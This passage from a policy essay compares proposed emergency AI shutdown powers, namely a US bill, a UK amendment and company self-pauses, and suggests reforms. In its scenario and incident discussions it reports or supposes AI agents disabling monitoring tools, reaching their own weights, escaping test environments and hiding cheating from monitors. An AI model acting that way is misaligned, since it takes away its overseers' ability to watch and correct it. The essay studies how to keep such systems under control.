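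This trigger is too narrow in one way, because the incident must already have occurred. A credible risk of an incident would matter only for the graduated steps, such as slowing a model down, that the department might require companies to be able to take. The list also omits the theft of a model's weights by people and jailbreaks like the one behind the June shutdown. Officials who wanted to act on such a jailbreak would still turn to export control law, which the bill leaves in place.

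In another respect the trigger is very broad, because the items on concealment and unintended goals have no minimum level of harm. An agent that cheated on a programming task and hid it from a monitoring tool would meet both definitions. The main protection against a drastic order then is the requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which the secretary would be the first to interpret.

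The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This protects safety research, but the July 2026 OpenAI incident began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have claimed the exemption. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. The government's argument is better, but the two sides should not have to settle the question during a break-in. The exemption would be clearer if it covered only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

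The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold. But a company that earned $40 billion a year from its models would take in about $110 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting everything down. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more. The European Union's AI Act avoids setting fines too low for large companies by tying its largest fines to worldwide revenue.

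### A shutdown under H.R. 9917, day by day

Suppose an AI agent that schedules maintenance for a power company disables a monitoring tool and gains access to its own weights. The developer's staff notice the same day.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer learns of the incident. It has 15 days to report it. |
| 4 | The power company alerts Homeland Security. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. |
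| 5 | The secretary orders the model shut down for all customers. The developer must preserve the weights and logs, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. |
| 7 | The developer's 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider run out. Asking does not suspend the order. |
| 12 | The secretary's answer is due, five days after the petition. Silence counts as a refusal. |
| 16 | The developer's report on the incident is due, 11 days after the shutdown. |
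| 65 | The developer's last chance to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. |

The developer would probably go to court well before Day 65, though the draft does not settle whether it must wait for the secretary's answer. The court has no deadline either. If the developer filed on Day 12 and the judges took as long as they did in Anthropic's supply chain case, they would rule on Day 212.

If engineers proved on Day 8 that the weights had never left the building, and fixed the flaw, the draft still would not require the secretary to lift the order. Congress might not know the facts, because the draft sets no deadline for the secretary's report to it. The draft's rules are strict for the company's petition but loose for almost everything that would restrain the secretary.

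The 15-day reporting deadline is also too long. California's 2025 law on frontier models allows the same period for most incidents but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a similar federal rule, officials could have learned of a threat to the power grid by Day 2, instead of hearing about it from a customer.

### Britain's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel's amendment had 11 co-sponsors, including Labour and Conservative members, and the support of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Officials could act under NC12 before any deaths or damage occurred. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system was contributing to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that large-scale disruption or loss of life was reasonably likely. British courts have treated "reasonable" as a requirement they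 can enforce since they abandoned the majority's view in *Liversidge*.

NC12 is strongest on preparation. Data centers would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and rehearse regularly. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. H.R. 9917 requires companies to be able to shut a model down, but it does not require them to practice.

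The drafting has gaps, however. The power covers only AI systems that a substantial number of people in Britain, or an essential service, can use. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, saying that the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But a model still inside its developer's laboratory would probably fall outside the definition. The special route to the High Court applies only when ministers use force against an operator that has broken the preparation rules, so a company that obeyed a shutdown order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

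NC12 never came to a vote. The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, voted on three other amendments and passed it, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He and Sobel also pursued it through new bills, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports.

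The UK government seemed undecided for a while. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later, the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and opposed a last-resort power (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

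On October 19 the UK government proposed an amendment to a bill, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She also objects that Parliament had perhaps a single day to examine it. Her complaint about the timing is fair, but powers to inspect and test would give officials the independent evidence they need before any shutdown. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, when a Lords committee called the government's approach to national resilience complacent (Martin (2026), *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

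### Rules that would apply before an emergency

California returned to the subject in November 2026 with recommendations that included a shutdown proposal. According to Bureau of AI, using it would depend on someone recognizing an imminent catastrophe. That standard would let officials act earlier than H.R. 9917 does, but they would be acting on a forecast instead of an event. A state's reach is also limited, because California can give orders to a company based in San Francisco, but many of the computers that run the company's models are in other states.

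Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined federal legislation the same month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

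David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write rules that suited itself. Anthropic would benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. But evaluators inside the laboratories would constrain Anthropic too. The waiting period would also give legislators time to act, which weakens the case for bypassing them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalize AI systems already in use. If Congress passed it, the ban would have more democratic legitimacy than any emergency order, because legislators would have debated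 and voted on it first. The ban would still need something like a shutdown power, because it would not stop a system that someone had built illegally or by accident.

China's four-phase emergency framework focuses less on a single shutdown switch than H.R. 9917 does, and its last phase is recovery. H.R. 9917 has almost no provisions on recovery, such as what a developer must prove before restarting a model.

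No national law can stop a model running in another country, so governments would also need to warn one another. Governments agreed to do this for nuclear accidents in a treaty on early notification in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement covering human oversight of AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Governments would agree more easily on a duty to report incidents than on a duty to shut down a model, because reporting would not let foreigners decide what their companies may run.

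### Objections to a shutdown power

Attackers can try to use any switch that officials can use. CyberScoop's opinion piece on H.R. 9917 compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read private messages. In the June debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a member said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses from China.

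The comparison with the Clipper chip is weak because under H.R. 9917 the government would send an order to a company that can already switch off its own model, and would hold no key or button itself. NC12's special equipment and secure line might give attackers more to exploit. In either country the easiest attack would probably be a forged order, which a company can defend against by calling back on a known number and requiring two officials to confirm.

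A shutdown also hurts people who depend on the model or on the data center that houses it. Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centers "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation", and most British ones are in or near London. Closing a whole data center to stop one AI system could do more damage than the system would. H.R. 9917 deals with this better because it requires the department to consider backup systems and earlier versions of a model when writing its rules. But it does not require hospitals or utilities to have a backup, and a shutdown order issued before they have one could cause serious harm.

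Political misuse is harder to rule out. Under H.R. 9917, a cabinet member whom the president can fire would decide that an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the company's first appeal. After the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, nobody can dismiss the risk that an administration would use the power against a company it disliked. It could also ignore an incident at a company it favored, because the secretary "may" give an order but doesn't have to. Supporters can reply that the bill at least names the permitted grounds, which the June letter did not. That is an improvement, but the bill defines concealment and unintended goals so loosely that much of the improvement is lost.

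Finally, critics doubt that a national switch would accomplish much. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about superintelligent systems built in the United States. They are right about foreign models and stolen copies. But NC12 was written for AI systems running in British data centers, and switching off one that was attacking British hospitals would help, regardless of what happened abroad.

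Britain depends on foreign developers for AI models. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued in December that no single country could pass an AI law, and that a British one could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Smith cites research that developers already delay or withhold 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The risk of losing access is a much stronger reason to avoid burdensome everyday rules than to reject a power that officials might use once in ten years, since few companies would give up a large market over such a power.

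The June shutdown had already shown the risk of depending on foreign companies, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited it in Parliament four days later. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes the head of a British cloud company who wants the government to buy more British technology for the same reason, though his company could profit if it did.

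### When companies stop their own models

Companies can stop their models without a new law and much faster than an official could. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

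The autumn pause also covered training runs. H.R. 9917 provides for stopping a model's operation and cutting off its users, but does not mention halting a training run. An order to "shut down" a system might cover one, but a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not yet a system.

A company's ability to act quickly helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not in June 2026. ITPro reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. A company also decides for itself when to end a pause, while its competitors keep working. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that was long enough.

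A law could use the companies' speed and still correct for their incentives. It could require a developer to stop a system automatically when certain events set off an alarm, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, and to notify the government within hours. Officials would then mostly decide whether the developer may restart it. That would be a better use of their time, because the danger would no longer be growing while they examined the evidence.

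### What a time-limited authority would need

H.R. 9917 is a reasonable starting point, and a few changes would turn it into a time-limited authority:

- An order would lapse after seven days unless a judge had upheld it, and would last longer than 30 days only with the legislature's consent.
- The trigger would include an imminent incident and would set a minimum level of danger for concealment and unintended goals.
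- The report to Congress would be due within a day or two of the order.
- Someone other than the secretary would hear the company's appeal.
- Developers would report the most dangerous incidents within 24 hours.
- Officials would have to use this law in place of older, looser ones.
- Companies that obeyed a verified order in good faith would have protection from lawsuits, which the draft does not give them.

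From NC12 it could borrow the rehearsals and the review before a restart.

Drafting alone won't settle other disputes, such as whether the power should cover training and unreleased models. The July incident suggests that it should, since a model OpenAI never intended to sell did most of the damage. Developers can object that officials would then be judging unfinished research, the work officials understand least. A brief halt to a training run does little harm if the developer has saved the run's progress, so a power to pause training for a few days is easier to justify than a power to cancel it.

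Emergency orders are harder to apply to models with published weights. H.R. 9917 requires the department to consider how a developer releases its weights, but an order to the developer would not affect copies that others already have. A legislature could give officials power over the cloud companies that run those copies, but this would make many more businesses subject to emergency orders. It could also restrict publication beforehand, as Gladstone AI suggested in 2024, but this would affect every user of open models to prevent a rare emergency.

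Legislators also have to decide who pays for a mistaken shutdown. NC12 would let the High Court order compensation in some cases, while H.R. 9917 does not mention it. Officials have less reason to be careful if the government never pays, but if it always pays, they may hesitate when minutes matter, and a developer whose own negligence caused the danger could profit from it. The government would avoid most of these problems by compensating customers, and compensating the developer only if a court finds that the order was unjustified.

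The hardest disagreement is over who should issue the first emergency order. A minister answers to voters but may have political motives. The head of a technical agency may understand the evidence better, but voters cannot remove her, though a president may be able to. Requiring both officials to sign would make misuse less likely, but it would let either one block an urgently needed shutdown.
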